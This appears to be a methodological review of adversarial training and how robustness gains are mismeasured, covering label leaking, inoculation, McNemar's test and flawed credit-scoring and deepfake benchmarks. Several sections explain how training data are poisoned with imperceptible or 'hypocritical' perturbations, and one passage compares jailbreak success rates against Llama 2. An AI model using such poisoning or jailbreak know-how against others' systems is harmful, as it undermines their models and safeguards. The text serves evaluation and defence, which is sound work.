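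In an example from the same paper, a line consists of strips of width ε, labelled alternately negative and positive. A classifier that labels each strip correctly makes no errors on clean points, but an attacker can move every point into a neighbouring strip, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always answers "positive" has learned nothing, yet it is more robust because it is right half the time with or without an attack.

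The figures below come from *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) and a paper by Wang and colleagues. The two papers share an author and most of their baselines. All the figures are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and no extra training data. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
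|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 82.9 | 46.7 |
| TRADES | 79.7 | 47.6 |
| MART | 77.9 | 46.7 |
| PGD training with RPAT (2025) | 83.2 | 48.0 |
| RAAT (2026) | 83.7 | 47.9 |

Compared with plain PGD training, TRADES lowers clean accuracy by 3.3 points and raises robustness by 0.9 points. MART, which treats misclassified training images differently from the rest, lowers clean accuracy by 5 points without improving robustness on this test. The two newest methods improve on plain PGD training in both clean accuracy and robustness, so part of the usual loss in clean accuracy comes from the training method and is not inevitable. But they improve by only about a point, and their accuracy on clean photographs is still some 11 points below that of ordinary training.

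Both new methods start from an observation about difficult training images. Wang and Liu measured how far an attack moves the model's internal scores for each class. In an adversarially trained network, successful attacks had moved the scores less than failed ones. They conclude that training constrains the model too strongly on the difficult images, flattening its response to them without moving the decision boundary away. RPAT therefore trains the model so that its scores change smoothly, in proportion to the perturbation. Wang and colleagues studied training images whose predicted class an attack could change with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Weakening the training perturbations on these images left robustness almost unchanged and could raise clean accuracy, whereas weakening them on the other images badly reduced robustness.

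Another approach uses more data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) has an ordinary model label additional inputs, then trains the robust model on these and the original data. One version applies the TRADES penalty to both sets. The robust model learns both to copy an accurate model on clean inputs and to resist perturbations.

### When an attacker perturbs the training data

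So far the trainer has made the perturbations, but an attacker may have altered the training data beforehand. A company that has to release its data, for example, could do this to stop competitors from building a good model with it. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, trained one network to add faint noise to images while a second network, standing in for the victim, learned from the result. They left every label correct. They then trained classifiers in the ordinary way on the altered images and tested them on clean ones:

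| Dataset | Trained on clean images (%) | Trained on altered images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten digits | 99.3 | 0.25 |
| ImageNet, two classes | 88.5 | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 77.3 | 28.8 |

Guessing would score 10% on MNIST, so a score of 0.25% means that the classifier had learned a systematic but wrong rule. When Feng and colleagues showed the classifiers only the noise, they gave the intended label between 73% and 95% of the time, depending on the dataset. The classifiers had learned to classify by the noise, which is absent from clean test images.

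Adversarial training is a good defence against tampered training data. Tao and colleagues tampered with CIFAR-10 in six ways, one of them Feng's. Ordinary training on the tampered images gave clean accuracies between 9.4% and 61.4%. Adversarial training on the same images gave between 82.8% and 86.7%, about what it gives on untampered images. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, so the defence depends on searching for the worst perturbation. One of the six methods added the same random pattern to every image in a class, with a different pattern for each class. It took about six seconds to prepare, while Feng's took more than five days, and ordinary training on the resulting images did no better than guessing.

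The defence works because an attacker who moves each image by at most ε leaves the original within ε of the tampered version. A model that correctly classifies everything within ε of the tampered image therefore also classifies the original correctly. In Tao and colleagues' terms, the clean loss on the original data can never exceed the adversarial loss on the tampered data. The guarantee holds only if the trainer's budget is at least as large as the attacker's, and it weakens as the trainer's budget grows beyond that.

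A planted pattern is an extreme case of the shortcuts that reading models learned from distracting sentences. Tao and colleagues tried the same defence on a shortcut that is also present in ordinary test data. Their images had a handwritten digit stacked on a CIFAR photograph, with the digit always matching the photograph's class. Ordinary networks scored 99.9% or more but fell to about 49%, no better than guessing between the two classes, when the digits were shuffled. They had ignored the photographs, and the clean test could not show it. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training with a budget of 0.3 on every pixel, without success. Tao and colleagues succeeded by changing the threat model, letting the training attack change the digit without limit but not the photograph. The networks then scored about 90% whether the digits matched or not.

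### Clean accuracy can return without robustness

These experiments measured accuracy on clean images, but adversarial training is also supposed to give robustness. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) asked whether it still does after an attacker has tampered with the training set. The attacker alters each CIFAR-10 training image by up to 8/255, and the trainer, unaware of this, runs PGD adversarial training on the altered images. The model is then tested on clean images and on images perturbed by AutoAttack.

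Four existing kinds of tampering did little harm, with robust accuracies between 44.8% and 47.3%. A new kind did much more. Tao and colleagues call it hypocritical perturbation, because it makes each training image easier to classify correctly:

| Training images | Trainer's budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 8/255 | 82.2 | 47.0 |
| Hypocritical | 8/255 | 88.1 | 35.4 |
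| Hypocritical | 14/255 | 80.0 | 48.6 |

Clean accuracy rose by about 6 points while robust accuracy fell by more than 11. Someone who checked only clean accuracy would conclude that the tampered data were better.

The artificial task with many weak features shows how this happens. Adversarial training with budget $\varepsilon$ discards a weak feature of size $\eta$ because the training attack can reverse it. Before training, the attacker raises the feature's size to $\eta + \varepsilon$ in the training images. The training attack can then reduce it only to $\eta$, which still points to the right label, so the model keeps the feature. In the test images the feature has its natural size, and an attack with budget $\varepsilon$ easily reverses it. In this task the trainer needs a budget of $\eta + \varepsilon$ to remove the feature. A budget of $2\varepsilon$ is enough for any data, because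 the attacked test image is within $\varepsilon$ of the original, which is within $\varepsilon$ of the tampered version.

On CIFAR-10, the best perturbation budget for PGD training was 14/255, which restored robustness and lowered clean accuracy by 2 points. Finding it took repeated runs of a compute-intensive procedure. The attack also requires control of most of the data. Against PGD with 20 steps, the model trained on untampered images scored 50.6%, compared with 43.7% when 20% of the training images were left clean and 49.2% when 60% were left clean.

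### Training on images that look mislabelled

The theory behind these results assumes that real photographs contain something like the weak features, which Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features. They define a feature as useful if it correlates with the correct label, and as robust if that correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation. A non-robust feature is useful on clean data, but an attacker can alter it to mislead the model.

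To find out whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set with nothing else to learn from. For each CIFAR-10 image, they chose a different class as the target, perturbed the image slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as the target, and gave it the target's label. A dog might be labelled "cat", for example, but still look like a dog to a person, so the whole training set appears mislabelled. They then trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on clean images with their true labels.

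The new network scored 63.3% when the experimenters chose the target classes at random, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the score was 87.9%, compared with 96.6% after ordinary training. Only the perturbations tied the training images to their labels, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in clean images of each class and help to identify it.

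In this design, a perturbation might slightly strengthen a visible, robust feature of the target class, and the network could learn from that feature. Gabriel Goh, whose analysis Ilyas and colleagues cite, found that this could account for a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment addresses this by giving every image of one class the same target, so that all dogs are labeled "cat". The visible features then consistently predict the wrong label, and a network that relied on them would call real dogs cats. The network trained this way still scored 43.7% on clean images.

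These results suggest why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean data. Ordinary training uses any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it, and adversarial training removes some of those patterns. The results also suggest that adversarial examples made on one network often fool another because networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar fragile patterns. In the experiment, the network designs that learned most from the set that looked mislabelled were also the ones that the original network's adversarial examples fooled most often.

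The main objection is that not all adversarial examples work this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not transfer between networks, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful about clean images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in one set of trained parameters. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these exist, and claim only that useful non-robust features are one cause of vulnerability. Removing a useful feature should reduce clean accuracy, but repairing a blind spot need not, so the size of the unavoidable loss depends on how much of the vulnerability comes from each.

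### When ignoring a change is the mistake

Adversarial training rewards a model for giving the same answer throughout the permitted set $S$, which is right only if the correct answer is the same throughout $S$. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when it isn't in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They looked for changes that alter what a picture shows but not the model's answer, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

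For a given MNIST digit, a program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it as far as the perturbation budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. The program succeeded on 21% of images at a budget of 0.3 and on 37% at 0.4. At 0.4, 88% of the handmade changes succeeded. People can usually read digits after perturbations of this size, but not when someone designs the perturbation to turn one digit into another.

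One model comes with a proof that it gives the original label for at least 87% of test digits, whatever changes an attacker makes within a limit of 0.4. On 100 of the program's images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labellers only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it treats the original label as the right answer even when the image now shows a different digit.

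Adversarial training made networks less likely to agree with people when a perturbation changed how people labeled an image. On images relabeled after perturbations with a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a PGD-trained network never did. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with rising budgets, agreement fell as the budget grew, and even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack raised agreement, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

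A clean test doesn't show whether a model ignores changes that turn one digit into another. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so images halfway between a 3 and a 5 rarely appear in the test set, and misclassifying them barely affects a model's accuracy. A perturbed test can be worse, because it keeps the original image's label even when the perturbation has changed the digit, so a model that ignores the change is scored as correct.

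Whether a perturbation can change an input's correct label depends on the perturbation budget and the kind of data. At 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget, a designed pattern can make a photograph of a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and at 25/255 perturbations can reliably mislead people about CIFAR-10 images. The usual 8/255 leaves some margin, but no simple measure of size can guarantee in general that the label stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that always agreed with human judgement would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, since it could be used to label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. For text, a limit on the number of changes protects the label even less, because substituting a single word can reverse the answer. Before a score on perturbed data can count as robustness, people have to relabel a sample of the perturbed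 inputs, and the experimenter has to correct or drop those whose answer has changed.

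## What else could explain a better score on perturbed data?

Even when the labels are correct, a retrained model may beat the clean-trained one on a perturbed test for reasons other than robustness. The model may have had more training, the perturbation may have contained a clue to the answer, the model may have learned patterns specific to one test set, or the difference may be due to chance. Controls exist for all of these, and most need far less computation than adversarial training.

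### More data, more training

Adding perturbed examples to a training set makes it larger, and fine-tuning a finished model on them gives it extra training steps. Either can raise accuracy on any test, clean or perturbed. A control model gets the same number of extra examples and training steps, but its extra examples are clean or randomly perturbed. Random perturbations as large as the attack's make the better control, because they add similar variety without being chosen to cause errors.

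Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran this comparison on ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They kept the amount of data fixed by replacing half the images in each training batch with perturbed versions. After 90,000 training steps, they tested the networks on 50,000 images perturbed with FGSM, which could change each pixel by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale. A network with ordinary training labelled 36.7% of the images correctly, and two networks trained on random noise scored 32.7% and 31.8%. A network trained on a one-step attack that pushes each image towards the class the network considers least likely scored 72.2%. Random noise also adds variety to the training data but didn't raise the score, so variety alone explains none of the gain.

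Longer training can raise a score by as much as many reported improvements. The ordinary network scored 76.8% on clean images after 90,000 steps, and 78.4% in an experiment that ran for about 150,000. Comparing the shorter run with the longer one would show a gain of 1.6 points unrelated to perturbations. Jia and Liang's control model, trained from scratch on the original questions, guards against the same mistake.

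A model may also do better on perturbed data because it has improved in general, so the change in clean score should be reported next to the matched gain. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's ELECTRA-base gained 5.2 points on clean questions, and some of its gain on perturbed questions probably comes from the same general improvement. Kurakin and colleagues compared networks of different sizes, and the larger ones were already more accurate on clean images. To account for this, they divided each network's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy and compared the ratios. The ratio corrects for general improvement but, like the gap between the two scores, it also looks better when a model gets worse on clean data.

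### When the perturbation gives away the answer

A ratio above 1 should be impossible, yet Kurakin and colleagues got one. They trained one network on FGSM images and another on the least-likely-class attack, and tested each on the attack it had trained on. The table gives the percentage of correct labels at three perturbation budgets:

| Attack in training and test | Clean images | Budget 2 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
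|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6 | 86.2 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3 | 72.8 | 73.4 | 72.0 |

The FGSM network did about 10 points better on images altered to fool it than on the originals. FGSM uses the correct label to decide which way to move each pixel, then moves them all in one simple, predictable step. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to recognise this step and infer the label from it, which they called label leaking. The effect disappeared with attacks that don't need the true label. It also disappeared with attacks that take many small steps, presumably because the changes they make are more varied.

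They count a label as leaked when the network classifies an image correctly if the attack used the true label but incorrectly if it didn't. By this count, the adversarially trained MNIST network from Goodfellow and colleagues' original FGSM paper leaked 79 labels out of 10,000 at a budget of 0.3. Nobody had noticed, because the attack caused many more errors than the leak corrected. A leak can therefore inflate robust accuracy without raising it above clean accuracy.

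The cause is somewhat disputed. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect in networks whose training images were made without the true labels. It attributes the effect to training on one-step attacks, after which a small step along the sign of the gradient can lower the loss and so help the network. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) shows how this could happen. A network can do well in one-step training by curving its loss surface so that a single gradient approximates it poorly, which is a form of gradient masking. On either account, the score is high because the attack fails.

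By definition, a threat model's permitted perturbations include no change at all, so an attacker who finds nothing better can submit the original image. Accuracy under the worst permitted perturbation therefore can't exceed clean accuracy on the same inputs, and a higher score under attack is a warning that something is wrong with the test. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's retrained ELECTRA-small did better on perturbed questions than on clean ones, which should have raised this concern.

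A score below the clean one doesn't guarantee robustness, though. The least-likely-class network in the table satisfies the rule at every budget. But when Kurakin and colleagues repeated the same attack in many small steps, the accuracy of a network trained this way fell to 29.1% at a budget of 2 and 1.5% at a budget of 16, barely better than a network with ordinary training. Carlini and colleagues recommend also checking that the attack's success rate rises with the budget and that very large perturbations reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. This check would have caught the problem, since both networks in the table score higher at a budget of 8 than at 2.

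### A credit model that improved under attack

The same warning sign appears in a recent study of loan applications. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a borrower would repay or default, using nearly 400,000 loans from Lending Club, a platform where individuals lent to one another. Their attacks changed only what an applicant could plausibly misstate, such as income, existing debts and the purpose of the loan. For each attack, they trained a model on a mixture of 80% clean and 20% perturbed records, then tested it on clean records and on every attack.

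One of their models is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The main measure is ROC AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan as safer than a randomly chosen default. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The last two columns give the share of each kind of loan that the model classified correctly.

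| Training | Test | ROC AUC | Repaid loans | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.904 | 0.839 | 0.758 |
| Clean | FGSM | 0.862 | 0.839 | 0.650 |
| Clean | Random corruption | 0.861 | 0.806 | 0.737 |
| FGSM | Clean | 0.898 | 0.860 | 0.710 |
| FGSM | FGSM | 0.947 | 0.860 | 0.868 |
| FGSM | Random corruption | 0.855 | 0.830 | 0.687 |

The FGSM-trained model ranks loans better on FGSM-perturbed data than on clean data. In the last two columns, FGSM leaves accuracy on repaid loans unchanged for both models, while the random corruption, which overwrites some values with their extremes, lowers it. The most likely explanation is that the FGSM test altered only the defaults. The paper gives "Fully Paid" as the attack's target and describes a variant that pushes defaulted loans towards that class. This is consistent with the explanation, though the paper doesn't state that the repaid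 loans were left unaltered. If they were, every perturbed record is a default, and a model that has learned to detect the perturbation can use it to identify defaults.

We can also infer from the scores how Niewzwaag and colleagues made the test records, which they do not spell out. In a logistic regression, an FGSM attack towards "repaid" moves every feature in whichever direction raises the model's repayment score. A fresh attack on the FGSM-trained model could therefore only make it miss more defaults, yet the share it caught rose from 0.710 to 0.868. The test records must have come from an attack on another model, most probably the clean-trained one. The FGSM-trained model had seen records with that shift in training and had learned to treat it as a sign of default.

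Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They write that the fixed perturbation creates a shift that the model "learns to recognise", which makes perturbed defaults easier to separate. But they present the result as a large gain in robustness, and it may be the opposite of what a lender needs. Applicants who will repay also round up their incomes, and this model would probably rate them as riskier for it. Two controls would settle whether the retrained model is more robust: altering repaid and defaulted loans in the same way, and attacking that model directly. The random corruption already comes close to the first control, since it changes both kinds of loan, and there the FGSM-trained model does slightly worse than the clean-trained one.

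Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the whole study on loans from Prosper, another lending platform. A neural network trained on FGSM records scored 0.705 on clean loans and 0.811 on attacked ones, while a clean-trained network scored 0.588 under the same attack. The FGSM-trained network's two scores varied by only about 0.01 between repetitions, so chance does not explain its improvement under attack. But because both datasets went through the same procedure, a flaw in that procedure could have affected both sets of results.

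### Learning the task or learning the test

Perturbed examples from one source tend to share a style, and a model trained on some of them may learn that style. This possibility complicates inoculation by fine-tuning, a popular method that Liu and colleagues designed to find out why a model fails on a perturbed test.

The researcher begins with a model trained on the original data and divides the perturbed test set into a small training part and a part for testing. The model then trains further on a few perturbed examples, perhaps 100, and later on larger samples that contain the smaller ones. Training stops when the score on *original* data held back for this purpose has not improved for five passes. This uses up no further perturbed examples, and it checks that the model isn't forgetting its original task. Then the model takes both tests again, with three possible outcomes:

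| Perturbed score | Original score | What Liu and colleagues infer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to near the original score | Holds | The original training data lacked variety | "and true is true" added to a sentence |
| Hardly changes | Hardly changes | The model cannot handle this kind of input | Misspelled words |
| Usually rises | Falls | The perturbed data conflict with the original data or contain a shortcut | Arithmetic questions |

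The hundred examples that nearly closed the gap on the added phrase were less than 0.03% of the original training data, so extra data or training could hardly explain the improvement. For misspellings, Liu and colleagues also tried a model that read individual letters as well as whole words. It did no better, so they suspect a weakness deeper than the model's vocabulary.

The method can't be used on every test set. If every example has the same correct answer, as in one set of antonyms where it was always "contradiction", the model only has to learn to repeat that answer. An unchanged score also means little if the perturbation had barely lowered the score in the first place. On sentences padded to great length, one model started only 2.5 points below its original score.

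The more serious objection is that closing the gap doesn't show whether the model learned the skill or the data set, as Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) argue in *Diversify Your Datasets*. They tested BERT on whether one sentence follows from another, using pairs that differed only in a number. For example, if a marriage lasted more than seven years, it lasted more than two. BERT got 40% of the pairs right before inoculation and did well after about 10,000 examples. By Liu and colleagues' reading, its original training data had lacked such sentences.

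Rozen and colleagues then trained BERT on pairs with numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, in sentences of the same form. It stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have stopped improving, although it did much better on numbers in its training range. They think it had mostly memorised pairs of numbers and how they compare. So on the same task, BERT appears to have lacked data in one test and to be unable to learn the skill in another.

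The result was different for sentences such as "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". After training on some verbs, BERT handled new verbs about as well as the ones it had seen. But when it had trained only on simple sentences, it did worse on complicated ones. So whether inoculation teaches a skill depends on how, and how much, the test differs from the training examples. The control is a second test of the same skill that differs from the training examples in one known way.

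Chen and Tanrikulu built such a control for reading comprehension by shuffling the sentences of each paragraph. As they trained ELECTRA-small on more randomly chosen examples, its score on the shuffled test levelled off and then fell, as one would expect if the model was learning the position of the distracting sentence. When they chose the most informative examples instead, the score kept rising.

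More than half of the paragraphs in their perturbed set had no distracting sentence. After inoculation with the chosen examples, accuracy rose by 24.9 points on questions with a distractor and by 3 points on those without one. The 3-point gain can't come from resisting distractors. It probably comes from familiarity with this particular pool of questions, since the model's score on the ordinary SQuAD test fell by nearly 3 points and its F1 on a separate set of trivia questions fell from 49.8 to 46.9.

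Inoculation can change which answers a model tends to give. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to judge whether a statement follows from a table, contradicts it or does neither. They reworded statements so that the right answer flipped between "follows" and "contradicts". After further training on 100 of these examples, the model's accuracy on the reworded test statements rose from 51.5% to 57.9%, while its accuracy on the full original test fell from 74.9% to 67.4%. Using 200 or 300 examples gave almost the same results.

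Most of this loss seems to be on original statements whose right answer is "neither", since accuracy on those that follow from or contradict the table fell by less than one point. Gupta and colleagues had made no reworded examples with the answer "neither", so the fine-tuned model had probably learned to choose it less often. If so, the loss came from the mix of answers in the perturbed examples, not from learning to read statements more carefully. Adding clean examples to the inoculation set, with the answers in their original proportions, would test this.

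### Success rates with different denominators

Sometimes a model appears to improve because of how somebody counted. Suppose that two models both have a robust accuracy of 40%, but one has a clean accuracy of 95% and the other 80%. If the attack success rate counts only previously correct answers, as Rivas and Frank's does, and the attack never corrects a wrong answer, the rates are

$$\frac{95-40}{95} \approx 58\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{80-40}{80} = 50\%.$$

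The less accurate model looks more robust only because it had fewer correct answers to lose. Jin and colleagues' method, which counts every wrong answer, gives 60% for both models. Adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy, so the attack success rate on inputs the model answered correctly before the attack can fall after retraining, even if the model answers no more attacked inputs correctly. Reporting clean and robust accuracy on the same full set of inputs avoids this problem and lets readers calculate a net success rate.

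Kurakin and colleagues give both kinds of figure for the many-step version of the least-likely-class attack. They made images to fool one network and tested them on a copy trained from a different random starting point. Among the images that the first network labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, 13% fooled the copy. Among all the attacked images, the copy mislabelled 32%. Networks of this kind mislabel about 22% of clean images anyway, which accounts for much of the difference.

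The choice of denominator can also change which attack looks stronger. By the narrower count, FGSM images fooled the copy 56% of the time, compared with 46% for images from a many-step version of FGSM. By the broader count, the two rates were nearly equal, at 52% and 51%.

With language models, the number of attempts also matters. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a comparison between two ways of getting Llama 2, an older open model, to comply with harmful requests. One had a reported success rate of 89% and the other 31%. But the first method made 392 attempts at each request and was scored on the best answer, while the second made only one attempt. A request that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

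Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the plain requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times, at a setting that made its answers more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. They also found that papers often define the success rate ambiguously and omit its calculation from their published code. A comparison between a clean-trained and an adversarially trained model is meaningful only if the attacker gets the same number of tries against both models.

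### Chance

Even when the test and the counting are sound, the difference may be no larger than chance would produce. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ test items right, the standard error of that share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For an accuracy near 50% on 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 3 points either way. The margin for the difference between two models, each tested on its own 1,000 items, is more than 4 points.

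Samples of this size are common because strong attacks are slow. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, measures robustness by running AutoAttack on 1,024 images. With Kurakin and colleagues' 50,000 images, the margin falls to about 0.4 points, but with CIFAR-10's full test set of 10,000, it is still about one point on a single robust accuracy. The newest training methods for ResNet-18 beat plain PGD training by 1.2 or 1.3 points under AutoAttack. If each model were tested on separate images, a gap of that size would fall just within the margin for the difference between them.

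Testing both models on the same images is a much better design, and Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing results example by example instead of averaging over the data set. Images that both models get right or both get wrong don't help show which model is better. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, only the retrained model is right on 60 and only the clean-trained model is right on 30, so the retrained model's accuracy is 3 points higher. McNemar's test uses the fact that if the models were equally good, the 90 disagreements should split about evenly, like 90 coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 would then come up only about twice in a thousand trials. The margin of error on the difference is under 2 points, less than half of what separate samples of the same size would give.

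Neither calculation accounts for random variation between training runs. Two networks trained the same way on the same data end up with different parameters if they start from different random values or receive the examples in a different order, and a larger test set does not reduce this variation. Gupta and colleagues trained their table model five times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the data, and the standard deviation of its accuracy on the test sets was between 1.4 and 1.9 points. Rozen and colleagues also averaged their inoculation results over five splits into training and test sentences.

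Scores under attack can vary more than clean scores. In the Prosper study, the clean-trained neural network's ROC AUC had a standard deviation of 0.023 on clean loans and 0.061 under DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the model's decision. The Lending Club results also varied under DeepFool. The clean-trained transformer caught 50.5% of defaults in the main results and 60.2% in an appendix that averages over several splits of the data. The test sets contained about 12,000 defaults, so sampling error on the loans accounts for less than one point of that difference. Every gain in a train-by-test table is measured from a clean-trained model's score, so researchers who repeat only the training of their new defence leave out the uncertainty in that baseline.

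## Must the test perturbations be made afresh for each model?

McNemar's test needs two models that have faced the same images. With perturbed data, this applies to the original images and not to the perturbations. An attack looks for changes that make one particular model fail, so two models under the same attack usually face different perturbations of the same photograph. Experimenters can make the perturbed inputs in three ways, each of which answers a different question:

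| Test | How experimenters make the perturbed inputs | Question that the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Once, then use them on every model | Does this model resist these particular inputs? |
| Regenerated | Anew for each model, with the same attack | How often does this attack succeed against this model? |
| Adaptive | With an attack adjusted to the model's defence | How often does an attacker who has studied this defence succeed? |

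A fixed test simulates an attacker who prepared inputs in advance, perhaps on another model, and can't revise them. A regenerated test simulates one who runs a standard attack on the model itself, and an adaptive test simulates one who knows how the defence works and tries to bypass it. These tests can only overestimate robustness, so the lowest score is the best estimate. Fixed and regenerated tests are the same for changes that don't depend on a model, such as blurring.

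### Why reused examples flatter the retrained model

Experimenters usually make a fixed test by attacking the original model, so its score on that test is as low as the attack could push it. The retrained model faces perturbations that exploit the original's weaknesses, and it would probably do better on them even if it were no more robust. Of the many-step adversarial images that fooled one of Kurakin and colleagues' networks, only 13% also fooled a copy trained in the same way, so the copy would seem to resist the other 87%.

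The retrained model has a further advantage if its training perturbations came from the same source as the test perturbations. It can learn to recognise perturbations made on the original model without becoming harder to attack. This probably explains why the credit model did better on attacked loans than on clean ones.

Reused examples can also be weaker than they look, as Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. They re-examined nine defences that adjust the input or the network while classifying. One, SODEF, added a layer to a TRADES-trained network. Its developers reported that the layer raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 53.7% to 57.8%. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the original network and reused the images on SODEF, SODEF scored 60.9%. But AutoAttack returns the unaltered image whenever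 it fails to cause a misclassification, so most of the reused images were clean. They then perturbed every image to raise the original network's loss as far as possible. SODEF scored 52.2% on these images, slightly below the 53.9% of the network without the extra layer.

### A benchmark of deepfake detectors

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested five models that classify a picture of a face as genuine or AI-altered. They trained each one from scratch on clean images and on eleven mixtures of 80% clean and 20% perturbed images. The perturbations came from FGSM, a four-step version of PGD, and FPBA, an attack on deepfake detectors that alters an image's frequency patterns as well as its pixels. All three attacks had a budget of 9/255.

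The training images came from the FaceForensics++ collection. The test images came from that collection and from Celeb-DF-V2, whose fakes were made with a different face-swapping method. Each collection had one clean test set and 15 perturbed ones, one for each pairing of the three attacks with the five clean-trained detectors. Testing five detectors, each trained in 12 ways, on these 32 test sets gave 1,920 evaluations.

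The retrained detectors therefore faced only perturbations designed to fool clean-trained ones. Serrano and colleagues call a test "white-box" if the perturbations were made using a detector with the same design and the same training collection. The label fits the clean-trained detectors, which face attacks made against them, but each retrained detector faces a fixed set of attacks made against its predecessor.

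In this "white-box" case, attacks on the clean-trained detectors succeeded 85.7% of the time on average, counting every attacked image that the detector misclassified. After the detectors were retrained on all three attacks, the rate was 1.1%. The retrained detectors therefore withstand old perturbations, such as those an attacker might have made on a previously released version, but these results don't show how they would fare against new perturbations made against them.

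One result suggests that the perturbations had become a clue. Detectors trained only on PGD images misclassified about 0.1% of the PGD test images. On clean images, their average ROC AUC was 0.955, so they ranked about 4.5% of pairs of a real and a fake image in the wrong order. Any cut-off misclassifies at least one image in each such pair, so the error rates on clean real images and clean fakes must add up to at least 4.5%. If the attack altered real images as well as fakes, the detectors did better on attacked images than on clean ones.

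Serrano and colleagues also trained detectors on two attacks and tested them on the third. The table shows their results beside the attacks' success rates against clean-trained detectors. In each case, the perturbations came from a clean-trained detector of the same design.

| Attack left out of training | FaceForensics++, clean training (%) | FaceForensics++, trained on the other two (%) | Celeb-DF-V2, clean training (%) | Celeb-DF-V2, trained on the other two (%) |
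|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6 | 29.7 | 65.1 | 68.1 |
| FGSM | 71.7 | 29.7 | 48.4 | 55.5 |
| FPBA | 85.8 | 35.7 | 45.5 | 64.1 |

On FaceForensics++, training on two attacks protected substantially against the third, but the success rates of 30% to 36% are far above 1.1%. On Celeb-DF-V2, every attack succeeded more often after adversarial training than before.

The Celeb-DF-V2 figures are hard to interpret because a detector that guessed at random would also misclassify half the images. The success rate includes images that the detector would have misclassified without any attack, so measuring the harm from the attacks requires the error rate on clean images. Serrano and colleagues report clean performance only as ROC AUC, which was 0.798 for the clean-trained detectors and slightly higher for the retrained ones, so retraining didn't make them worse at ranking clean faces.

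### How a mitigation rate can change sign

Serrano and colleagues summarise the effect of training with an attack mitigation rate, the share of the original attack success that adversarial training removed:

$$\text{AMR} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{orig}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{AT}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{orig}}}$$

Here $\text{ASR}_{\text{orig}}$ is the attack success rate before adversarial training, and $\text{ASR}_{\text{AT}}$ is the rate after it. A positive value should mean that training helped. The next table compares the reported rates for Celeb-DF-V2 with the values the formula gives for the average success rates. The average before adversarial training was 53.0%.

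| Training attack | Average success afterwards (%) | Reported mitigation (%) | Mitigation from the averages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 58.4 | +10.3 | −10.2 |
| FGSM | 66.1 | −36.6 | −24.7 |
| FPBA | 47.5 | −4.4 | +10.4 |

The reported mitigation is positive for PGD training even though attacks succeeded more often afterwards, and negative for FPBA training even though they succeeded less often. The most likely reason is that Serrano and colleagues calculated a mitigation rate for each detector and attack and then averaged the rates. For example, suppose that training raises one attack's success from 80% to 100% and lowers another's from 20% to 5%. The average success rises from 50% to 52.5%, but the mitigation rates are −25% and +75%, which average to +25%.

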